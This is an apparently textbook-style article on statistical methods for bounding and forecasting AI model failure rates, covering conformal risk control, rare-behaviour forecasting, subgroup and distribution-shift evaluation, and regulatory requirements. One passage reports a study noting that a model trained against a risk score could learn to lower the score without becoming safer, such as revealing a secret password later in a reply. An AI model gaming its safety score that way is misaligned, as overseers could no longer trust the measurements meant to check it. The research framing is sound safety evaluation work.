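If a model passes n tests without a failure and n is large, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n, so 3,000 tests give a limit of about 0.1%. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the numbers of failure-free tests needed for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1% as 29, 299 and 2,995.

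Developers multiply a failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does for language models. At a rate of 0.1%, a model would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have that rate, but its rate could also be much lower. For example, a model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and it would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

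Showing that a failure rate is below a lower limit takes far more tests. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company that should not release a self-driving car unless it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash. After each change to the software, it would have to decide whether the earlier miles still count.

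Clean tests are more useful when the failure rates being compared are higher. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 138 clean tests double the odds in favour of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate, and that 458 multiply them by ten. By the same formula, if the rates are one in two million and one in a million, multiplying the odds by ten takes about 4.6 million clean tests.

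### Releasing a model in stages

A hospital can limit the damage by starting with a small release. Suppose a model has passed n tests and the next stage contains m uses. For a failure rate p, the chance that the model passes every test and then fails at least once in the next stage is

(1 − p)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ]

Suppose the next stage of use is a tenth as large as the testing. The chance that the model passes every test and then fails at least once in that stage is at most 3.5%, whatever its failure probability per use, p. This is because a high p would probably have shown up in testing, and a low p would probably cause no failure in so few uses. The maximum rises to 25% if the stage is as large as the testing, and to 98% for a million uses after 3,000 tests, where the bound gives almost no protection.

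After each stage without a failure, the hospital can add that stage's uses to its evidence and make the next stage larger. If each stage increased the total by a tenth, the hospital would need 61 stages to get from 3,000 cases to a million. Doubling the total each time would take nine stages, but each would carry more risk.

The chance of a failure given clean tests is a different quantity from the 3.5%, because it depends on what the hospital believed about p beforehand. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only a few of these beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some small value, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues combined this approach with staged releases of self-driving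 cars. They calculate a lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation over the next stretch of driving, and the limit rises as safe driving accumulates.

Conditions may change between stages. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car with a clean record in autumn and winter that is about to drive in spring and summer. Assessors state how confident they are that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one, and the method calculates how much the old record should count. The result depends heavily on that judgement, which assessors cannot check using the old record.

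### Limits on the average and the tail

Many losses are not simply failures or successes. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the risk that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

risk ≤ average test loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 tests and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.039. To cover the average loss over the next m cases instead of the risk, developers replace 1/n with 1/n + 1/m, which raises the margin to 0.041 for 10,000 patients and 0.128 for 100. Unlimited testing would only reduce the margin for 100 patients to 0.122, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from which patients arrive.

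Hoeffding's inequality is loose when failures are rare. After 3,000 tests with no failures, it gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate, while the zero-failure formula gives 0.1%.

The average can also hide the cases that matter most. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (Fang, Chen and Liu, 2026) notes that two treatments can have similar average outcomes but very different results for the patients who do worst. A doctor might therefore compare treatments by a low quantile of the outcomes, or by CVaR, the average of a stated worst fraction of them.

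Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, developed limits for quantiles, CVaR and related measures. In its simplest form, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on 1,000 test cases and sort the losses.
2. Choose a margin for sampling error. At 95% confidence, a margin of 3.9 percentage points covers every loss level at once.
3. To limit a quantile, move up by the margin. The 90th percentile of the true losses is at most the 93.9th percentile of the test losses.
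4. To limit CVaR over the worst tenth, give 3.9% of cases the highest possible loss, and fill the remaining 6.1% with the highest test losses.

If the highest possible loss is 1 and the worst 6.1% of test losses average 0.5, the upper limit on CVaR is about 0.7. More than half of that limit comes from cases that nobody observed. Snell and colleagues make the limit less pessimistic by using narrower margins in the tail. Their limits hold for all these measures at once, so a regulator can ask about another measure after the test. To compare several models, developers divide δ by the number of models.

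*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) still finds that this approach often overestimates the risk. Developers may respond by making a model so cautious that its predictions are of little use.

These quantile and CVaR limits describe the whole population of cases. In a ward of 100 patients, the worst tenth is only ten people, and their average loss can be well above the limit.

### Conformal risk control

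Developers can adjust a model until its expected loss is low enough, rather than measure a fixed one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) does this with a setting λ, where higher values make the output more cautious. For the hospital alarm, a higher λ could mean warning nurses at a lower predicted probability. The loss is 1 if a patient deteriorates without a warning and 0 otherwise.

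The hospital needs n calibration records that it did not use for training. If B is the highest possible loss and α the target, it chooses the smallest λ for which

(sum of the calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For a target of 1%, the hospital can accept at most nine missed patients in 1,000 calibration records, and none in 100. With fewer than 99 records, it has to use the most cautious setting even if it misses no patients. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calculates that for a target of 10% and 1,000 records, the calibration losses may average at most 9.91%.

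The proof is short:

1. Imagine that the hospital already knows the next patient's loss at every setting, and let λ′ be the smallest setting at which all n + 1 losses average at most α.
2. If the next patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, the expected loss at λ′ is at most α.
3. The actual rule replaces the next patient's unknown loss with its maximum, B, so it never chooses a setting below λ′.
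4. Because a higher setting never increases the loss, the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most α.

Step 2 requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. Independent cases drawn from the same distribution are exchangeable. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of that distribution or the type of model.

Step 4 fails if more caution can increase the loss, as it can when the loss also counts false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this works well only if the loss rarely rises with caution. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the requirement that more caution never increase the loss with a requirement of stability,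 which roughly means that adding one record to the calibration set hardly changes the result.

Step 3 can make the rule too cautious, because the next patient's loss at cautious settings may be far below B. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a version whose assumed maximum depends on λ, and a way to improve on that version too.

### From the next patient to the next hundred

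The conformal guarantee applies to the average loss over possible calibration sets and possible next patients, so a particular hospital may still miss the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines growths in images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the 10% target.

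*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) calculates exactly how much such results vary when each case is either a hit or a miss. In conformal prediction, the model gives a range or set of answers, and a miss is a case whose true answer lies outside it. The number of misses among m future cases follows a beta-binomial distribution that depends only on m, the target miss rate and the number of calibration records. With 999 calibration records and a target of 10%, the miss rate varies as follows.

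| Future cases | Standard deviation of the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0.9 points |

The last row reflects chance variation in the calibration records, which affects all later patients alike and shrinks as records are added. Marques F. calculates that 128 records are enough to bring the long-run miss rate within 5 percentage points of a 10% target with 95% probability, while getting within 1 point takes 3,448. More records help little in a ward of 100 patients, because most of the variation there comes from the patients themselves.

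A hospital that wants to limit misses in a particular ward can aim for a lower miss rate than it needs. With 999 records and a target of 6%, it would have at most 10 misses among 100 patients about 95% of the time. The lower target leads to wider ranges or more warnings.

*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) provides a limit that covers every target at once, so the hospital can choose its target after seeing how wide the ranges are. With 1,000 calibration records, the limit at 95% confidence is 15 percentage points above the target for 100 future patients and about 5 above it for 10,000. This flexibility makes the limit looser than one for a single target chosen in advance.

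None of these guarantees applies to each group separately. An overall miss rate of 10% could mean 20% in group B and 8.9% in group A. A hospital that wants a guarantee for group B has to calibrate on enough records from that group.

### When future cases differ from the calibration records

If the population changes, the next patient is no longer equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and the proof fails. If only the inputs change (covariate shift), developers can weight each calibration record by how much more common its inputs have become. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes how this weighting restores the guarantee for conformal prediction.

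The weights make the records less informative. Suppose group B makes up 10% of 1,000 calibration records but half of a new ward. Each B record gets a weight of 5 and each A record a weight of 0.56. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted records are as informative as about 360 unweighted ones. For a ward with only B patients, they are as informative as 100. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that reducing the largest weights makes the estimate less variable but generally biases it.

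The hospital also has to know the weights. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a guarantee that holds as developers add records and update the setting, but when the data shift, it assumes the weights are known. If the hospital estimates them from a few new patients, errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee.

When the shift is unknown, guarantees are weaker. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives more weight to the calibration records developers consider most relevant, such as recent ones, and its guarantee loosens as the remaining difference between those records and new cases grows. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) reports that guarantees for changing data generally hold only in the long run or allow some deviation from the target.

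Using the model can cause the shift. Nurses who respond to warnings may prevent some patients from deteriorating, which changes the relation between readings and outcomes in later records. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) extends risk control to this situation.

### Forecasting the worst of a million cases

A test in which nothing fails can still contain near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use them to estimate how close a model will come to failure in a much larger deployment. Their method works like this:

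1. For each of m test queries, measure the probability p that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries reaches the i-th highest score.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = a × score + b, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back into a probability.

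Suppose a developer tests 999 queries and the fitted score rises by half a point each time queries become ten times as rare.

| Share of queries | Score | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 55% |

The test covers only the first two rows. The line predicts that the riskiest query in a deployment of a million queries will produce the behaviour about half the time.

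Small probabilities can add up over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the line to forecast this combined risk.

The main experiments used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average and too low 34% of the time, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude and 72% for a method that assumed normally distributed scores. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities were tiny, and absolute errors averaged less than 0.02.

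Forecasts were more accurate with larger tests. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues did not check forecasts over more than three orders of magnitude, and they always drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution.

### When the forecast is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states two assumptions behind the method. The tail must stay close to a straight line up to the size of the deployment, and the test must include the kinds of query that will produce the highest scores in use.

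The forecast error has several parts. One is sampling noise, which has the same form for every model and, with the usual settings, tends to make forecasts too high. Another comes from curvature. If the scores rise faster than the line as queries become rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. A further part arises when the test misses a rare, high-risk kind of query, which lowers the forecast. No change to the line-fitting can remove this error if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

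When Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This is much worse than in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where most forecasts were too high. The two studies used different queries and behaviours, so the direction of the error in one setting does not reliably predict its direction in another.

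Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits it better. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model could become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In one trial without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score.

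This training cut the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated navigation task. The errors themselves therefore shrank by factors of about 8 and 4. Schwarzer and Niekum designed both settings so that the test usually lacked a rare, high-risk kind of task. Simply training the model to reduce risk cut the squared error by a factor of 15 in the navigation task, but by a factor of less than 6 in the password game.

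On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. Earlier attempts with the main version had ruined the model's replies. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters.

Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the start of each reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and the trained model revealed it in none.

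### Searching for rare failures

Developers can also look for failures directly. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict which starting conditions would make a simulated driver crash or a simulated humanoid fall. The finished systems failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier versions, which had failed more often during training. The researchers then drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the finished system on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the system failed.

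| | Random testing | Targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: runs to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: runs to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: runs to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: runs to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give the median over five systems. When the methods are compared system by system, the median savings are factors of 198 and 3,100. The last two rows show how many runs it took to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

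Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than finding one failure, because the search selects difficult cases and developers have to correct for that. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and testers make them half of 1,000 tests. Hard situations are then 50 times as common as in actual use, so each failure in a hard test counts as 1/50 of a failure. If 25 of the 500 hard tests fail and none of the easy ones do, the estimated failure rate is (25 × 1/50) / 1,000, or 0.05%. At that rate, 1,000 random tests would have a 39% chance of producing at least one failure.

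This correction, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average as long as every situation in which the system can fail has some chance of being selected, but a single estimate can still be far off. In the example, one failure among the easy tests would count almost twice and raise the estimate from 0.05% to about 0.25%. If such failures exist but none turns up, the estimate is too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work if the finished system's failures are nothing like those of its earlier versions.

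Search and extrapolation therefore have different limitations. A search in the wrong places can miss whole kinds of failure, and Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use. It also has to cause failures, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that severe ones may be dangerous. Extrapolation needs no actual failures, but it needs a score for how close each case came to failing, and it cannot account for kinds of cases absent from the test.

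Developers can use a search for failures to check a forecast of how often a model will fail. If the search finds a new kind of failure, they can estimate how often such cases occur in use and add the resulting failures to the forecast. For example, if one case in 100,000 is of this kind and the model fails on half of them, the forecast rises by five failures per million uses. A test of 1,000 random cases would have had only a 1% chance of including at least one such case.

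## Building a test that looks for the worst case

A random sample of a hospital's records consists mostly of common types of patients. To find where the alarm fails, an assessor has to deliberately include rare patients and conditions in the test, collect enough records of each, and then search for weaknesses that nobody listed. The assessor should set the highest acceptable error rate before seeing any results, and use only records that were not used in training.

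### Listing the conditions

The list should cover the patients, the devices, the staff's working practices and how each might change. Changes in practice are easy to overlook. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. Doctors order more tests for sick patients, so an order helps predict disease. If the hospital starts testing everyone, the order no longer helps, even though the patients are the same.

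There are usually too many combinations of conditions to test one by one. Vonderhaar and colleagues discuss combinatorial testing, which covers as many combinations as possible with a manageable number of test cases. For ten yes-or-no conditions, six well-chosen test cases can cover every pair of values. They can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, so clinicians should add any larger combinations they consider dangerous.

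The assessor then decides how to treat each condition. If records of the condition exist, they can form a group in the test. If the condition changes readings in a known way, as a new thermometer might, the assessor can alter existing records to imitate it. Otherwise the hospital must collect new data or exclude the condition from the permitted use. The hospital can't rely on the model to decline such cases, because a model's confidence is unreliable where it has no data.

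### How many records each group needs

For an error rate p measured on n records, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. At an error rate of 10%, the margins are as follows.

| Records in the group | Margin either side |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points |
| 200 | 4.2 points |
| 400 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 3,500 | 1.0 point |

A random sample would need 10,000 records to include 1,000 from group B, so sampling from B directly takes fewer records. The assessor then has to weight each group by its real share when calculating the overall error rate.

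Some measures use only some of the records. A miss rate, for example, counts only the patients who deteriorated. If 5% of patients deteriorate, 1,000 records from group B contain about 50 who did, and a miss rate of 10% has a margin of error of 8 points, instead of the 2 points it would have if all 1,000 records counted. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports that small samples and few events made estimates for patient groups imprecise.

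Groups shrink quickly when the assessor combines characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, but only six of those 620 are Hispanic. If a model made no errors on these six, its true error rate for such patients could still be as high as 39%. Of the 32 groups by gender, age and ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients. Assessors often drop groups like these or merge them into "other", which can hide the failures they are looking for.

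Herlihy and colleagues instead fit a regression that predicts each group's error rate from its characteristics. The estimate for the six women then draws on the results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The regression also has a term for each combination of characteristics, so a group's estimate can differ from what its separate characteristics would predict. A penalty keeps these terms small unless the data support larger ones. The estimates were considerably more accurate than separate measurements, especially for small groups. But the penalty can also make a group with an exceptionally high error rate look ordinary. If errors in that group could kill someone, the hospital should collect more records.

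### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of 20 groups, and the assessor tests 50 records from each. On average, the worst group will appear to have an error rate of about 18.5% and the best about 3%. The measured rates differ only by chance, and the assessor has picked out the unluckiest group. With 1,000 records per group, the worst measured rate would still average 11.8%.

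Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for this selection. In simulations in *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), 90% intervals for the highest of many measurements contained the true value less than 1% of the time when there were no real differences, and 89% of the time when the differences were large. Groups that an algorithm finds in the data have the same problem. When there were no real differences, 90% intervals for groups found by a decision tree contained the true value 36% of the time.

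Held-out records correct the bias:

1. Split each group's records into two halves at random.
2. Find the group with the highest error rate in the first half.
3. Report that group's error rate in the second half.

In the example, the reported rate would now average 10%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that splitting widens the interval and may lead to the wrong choice, but that swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some precision. With only 25 records in the second half, the margin is about 12 points. If possible, the assessor should use all the original records to choose the group and then collect 400 new records from that group, which would reduce the margin to 3 points.

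The held-out figure is for the chosen group, which may not be the worst. If one of the 20 groups had a true error rate of 15%, an assessor using a first half with 25 records per group would usually pick a different group and report about 10%. To show that every group meets a limit, the assessor needs intervals that hold for all the groups at once. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a wrong interval by the number of groups. With 20 groups, this widens the margin for a group with 1,000 records from 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points.

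These wider intervals are still least reliable when the assessor picks the wrong group. Neufeld and colleagues used corrected 90% intervals in a simulation where one candidate was clearly best. The interval for the apparent winner contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when another candidate came first by chance.

Chance also exaggerates the gap between groups, which averages about 15.5 points in the example with 50 records per group. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found an upward bias in all six measures of group differences they examined. An assessor can correct the variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error of the groups' results. Estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the records adds more noise, which requires a second correction. In four simulated settings, 95% intervals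 contained the true variance 0% to 68% of the time with one correction and 93% to 99.7% with both.

The corrections can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues tested a model that predicts who earns over $50,000. Without corrections, its ability to identify high earners seemed to vary by race and age. With both corrections, the intervals for this variation included zero. This doesn't show that the model works equally well for everyone, because the smallest age group had only about 15 people (0.1% of the test set), which is too few to tell.

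*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that part of a real gap may be unavoidable, so the assessor should report each group's estimated lowest attainable error rate next to its measured one.

### Searching beyond the named groups

The worst group may be one that nobody thought to name. Four methods search more widely, and each needs different information from the assessor.

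| Search | Inputs, besides test records and the model's losses on them | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Worst subpopulation | The attributes that may define it and its minimum size | The highest average loss in any such subpopulation |
| Worst change in a stated relation | The relations that may change and a limit on the change | The estimated worst loss and a description of the change |
| Smallest reweighting that breaks a limit | The highest acceptable loss | The size of the shift that reaches it |
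| Smallest reweighting and alteration that breaks a limit | The highest acceptable loss and a price for each kind of change | The lowest total price and the altered dataset |

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) measures the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the population. Unlike a CVaR over individual losses, this measure keeps patients with the same attributes together, so it can't select only those the model got wrong.

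The test records show the loss for each patient, but not the expected loss for everyone with the same attributes. The method estimates it as follows:

1. On one part of the test records, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the attributes.
2. On the remaining records, average the predicted losses over the share α where they are highest.
3. Add the average difference between actual and predicted losses for the records in that share.
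4. Repeat with the parts exchanged, and average the results.

The assessor can also fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size for which the model meets that limit. In the earlier hospital example of two candidate alarms, with group as the only attribute, Model 1 errs on 4% of group A and 20% of group B, which makes up a tenth of patients. If the limit is a 10% error rate, Model 1 meets it for every subpopulation that contains at least 27% of patients. Model 2 errs on 7% of group A and 10% of group B, so it meets the limit for subpopulations of any size.

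One test used records of 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. Li, Namkoong and Xia set α at 5%, about the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. A simple linear model did about as well as three more complex ones, but for all four the worst-case loss was much higher than the average loss, up to six times as high.

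Another test compared four classifiers of satellite images. All four were 59% to 61% accurate on images from 2002 to 2013. One had the lowest average loss, but another, based on the image-and-text model CLIP, did best on the subpopulation test. On images from 2016 to 2018, which the test had not used, the CLIP-based model was the most accurate, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate and the others 31% to 33%.

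The method can only find weaknesses that the chosen attributes reveal. If the alarm fails for patients with a particular pacemaker and nobody recorded the pacemaker, the test averages those failures in with everyone else's. Adding attributes helps, but makes the second model's task harder.

### The worst change in a stated relation

Thams and colleagues ask the assessor to name the relation that might change. In a simulated version of their laboratory example, doctors order the test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. A shift parameter δ is added to the log-odds of ordering it. With δ = 1, the shares rise to 50% and 88%. For small shifts,

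loss after the shift ≈ current loss + gδ + ½Hδ²

where g and H come from the existing records. For this kind of shift, g measures whether the loss tends to be higher or lower when a doctor orders the test, comparing sick patients with sick and healthy with healthy. H describes how this effect changes as the shift grows. With several parameters, standard software quickly finds the worst shift within the limit.

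The limit keeps the worst case realistic. Without it, if the testing rates for sick and healthy patients can change separately, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

In the main experiment, a network classified computer-generated faces as male or female, and the frequencies of features such as baldness and lipstick could change. Across 100 simulated validation sets, the shifts that the method found reduced average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. One of these shifts reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Among other changes, it raised the share of older women who were bald from 5% to 11%.

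A rival search, which reweighted the records directly, predicted that accuracy would fall to 82.1% under its worst shifts, but actual accuracy was 88.9%. It had tended to select shifts with noisy estimates. The quadratic method predicted 86.3%, much closer to its actual result of 87.4%. However, the quadratic method still requires the relevant features to be recorded, and it cannot represent a change in how a given feature looks in the images.

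### The smallest shift that breaks a limit

Hospitals may find it easier to say what error rate they can't accept than how far their patients might change. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, therefore calculate the smallest shift, measured by the KL divergence, that raises the expected loss to a limit y:

stability = maximum over λ of λy − log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(λRᵢ)]

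Here Rᵢ is the loss on record i, or the expected loss for patients with the same attributes. Suppose the hospital's limit is 9% and only the share of group B can change. Model 1 reaches the limit when B makes up 31% of patients, which corresponds to a stability of 0.17. Model 2 reaches it at 67%, which corresponds to a stability of 0.93.

Namkoong and colleagues trained three models on 2015 survey data to predict whether people on low incomes had recently visited a doctor. They allowed shifts in a few characteristics, such as employment and health status, and set the limit at an error rate of 44%.

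| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

The boosted trees had the lowest error rate in 2015 but got much worse in later years, largely because they relied too much on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed. The other two models stayed steady and performed similarly. The test therefore identified the weakest model, but the gaps between scores were misleading, because the random forest scored much closer to the boosted trees than to logistic regression. Scores also become harder to estimate as the limit rises, because they depend more on a few records with very high losses.

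Reweighting records cannot represent a faulty sensor, because the fault changes the inputs themselves. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lets both the inputs and the weights change, and the assessor sets a penalty for each kind of change. In a test of neural networks that predict income, adversarial training gave the most stable model when input changes were penalised relatively lightly. When reweighting was penalised more lightly, a method that emphasises high-loss records did better. An assessor who tested only one kind of change could therefore choose the wrong model.

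Blanchet and colleagues also let one input change at a time to show what the model relies on. Two income models were unusually sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian, so they checked accuracy by race. The neural network's accuracy was 72% in the racial group where it was lowest, compared with 82% elsewhere. Adversarial training aimed only at the American Indian input raised that group's accuracy more than training aimed at all the racial inputs.

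These searches select a group or shift because its measured error is high, so the assessor should test it again on new records before reporting its error rate.

### Repeating the test

A single test set can misstate a model's performance by chance. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that real test data can severely overstate or understate performance in a subgroup, and that adding synthetic records reduced the largest errors in these estimates. However, synthetic records can't show how a model handles conditions that the generator never learned.

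For each shift on the list, the assessor should therefore draw many test sets, each with about as many patients as the hospital expects to treat. The table shows the average error rate for sets of 1,000 patients, with the range that contains the middle 90% of sets in brackets.

| Share of group B | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% (4.4–6.8%) | 7.3% (5.9–8.7%) |
| 30% | 8.8% (7.3–10.3%) | 7.9% (6.5–9.3%) |
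| 50% | 12.0% (10.3–13.7%) | 8.5% (7.0–10.0%) |

The ranges overlap at the 10% and 30% shares but not at 50%, so at the two lower shares the better model could do worse on the patients who actually arrive. A fixed percentile is more informative than the single worst set, which gets worse as the assessor draws more sets. For Model 1 at a 10% share, the worst of 20 sets averages about 7%, and the worst of 1,000 averages about 8%.

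The spread can also help in choosing a training method. Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente (2026) trained models on both the upper and the lower tail of the losses in *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning*. Under distribution shift, these models' results varied less between repeated tests than those of models trained with ERM, and their accuracy was competitive.

Redrawing the same records adds no new information about the model. If the test contains only 50 patients from group B, a thousand redrawn sets will reuse those 50, and the model's errors on them may not be typical of the group. The assessor should report the margin for each group alongside the spread.

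### What rules and standards ask for

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the people and setting the system is intended for. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

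As adopted in 2024, the Act applied both articles to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Assessors should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.

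The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper sets out an approach to learning assurance for machine learning that assists or works with people. Applicants define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the data cover them. They also estimate how well its performance will carry over to new data, and test its stability and robustness, including in unusual conditions.

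ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI. It covers safety requirements, dataset management, testing and the argument that the system is safe enough. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding.

None of the three requires developers to train a model with a worst-case objective. But besides providing evidence of coverage, developers have to show that the model performs adequately and withstands disturbances. None of the three sets a general minimum number of records per group, a smallest subpopulation to protect or a size of shift to withstand, so the assessor has to choose and justify these figures.

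## Deciding whether worst-case training is worth its cost

Since none of these rules requires a worst-case objective, developers must decide whether to use one. It usually raises the average error rate, and it requires extra tuning and either group labels or a well-chosen uncertainty set. It protects against changes that may never happen, and on real data it has worked best when developers knew which groups were at risk. Collecting a few hundred records from where the model will be used, or recording a missing variable, can help more.

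### Ordinary and robust methods on census and traffic data

The largest comparison on tabular data first appeared as *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The August 2025 revision by Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of source and target populations, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Conditional shifts were the most common. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and model class and tuning mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

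The 2023 version covers five datasets, 22 methods and 86,000 configurations, and gives more detail on individual shifts. The researchers trained models on data from one state, city or year and tested them on data from another. The table shows how much accuracy a well-tuned gradient-boosted tree model (XGBoost) lost and how much of that loss came from conditional shift. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy after the shift explained by accuracy before it, across all methods and settings.

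| Prediction | Change | Accuracy lost | Due to conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income over $50,000 | California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% | 0.50 |
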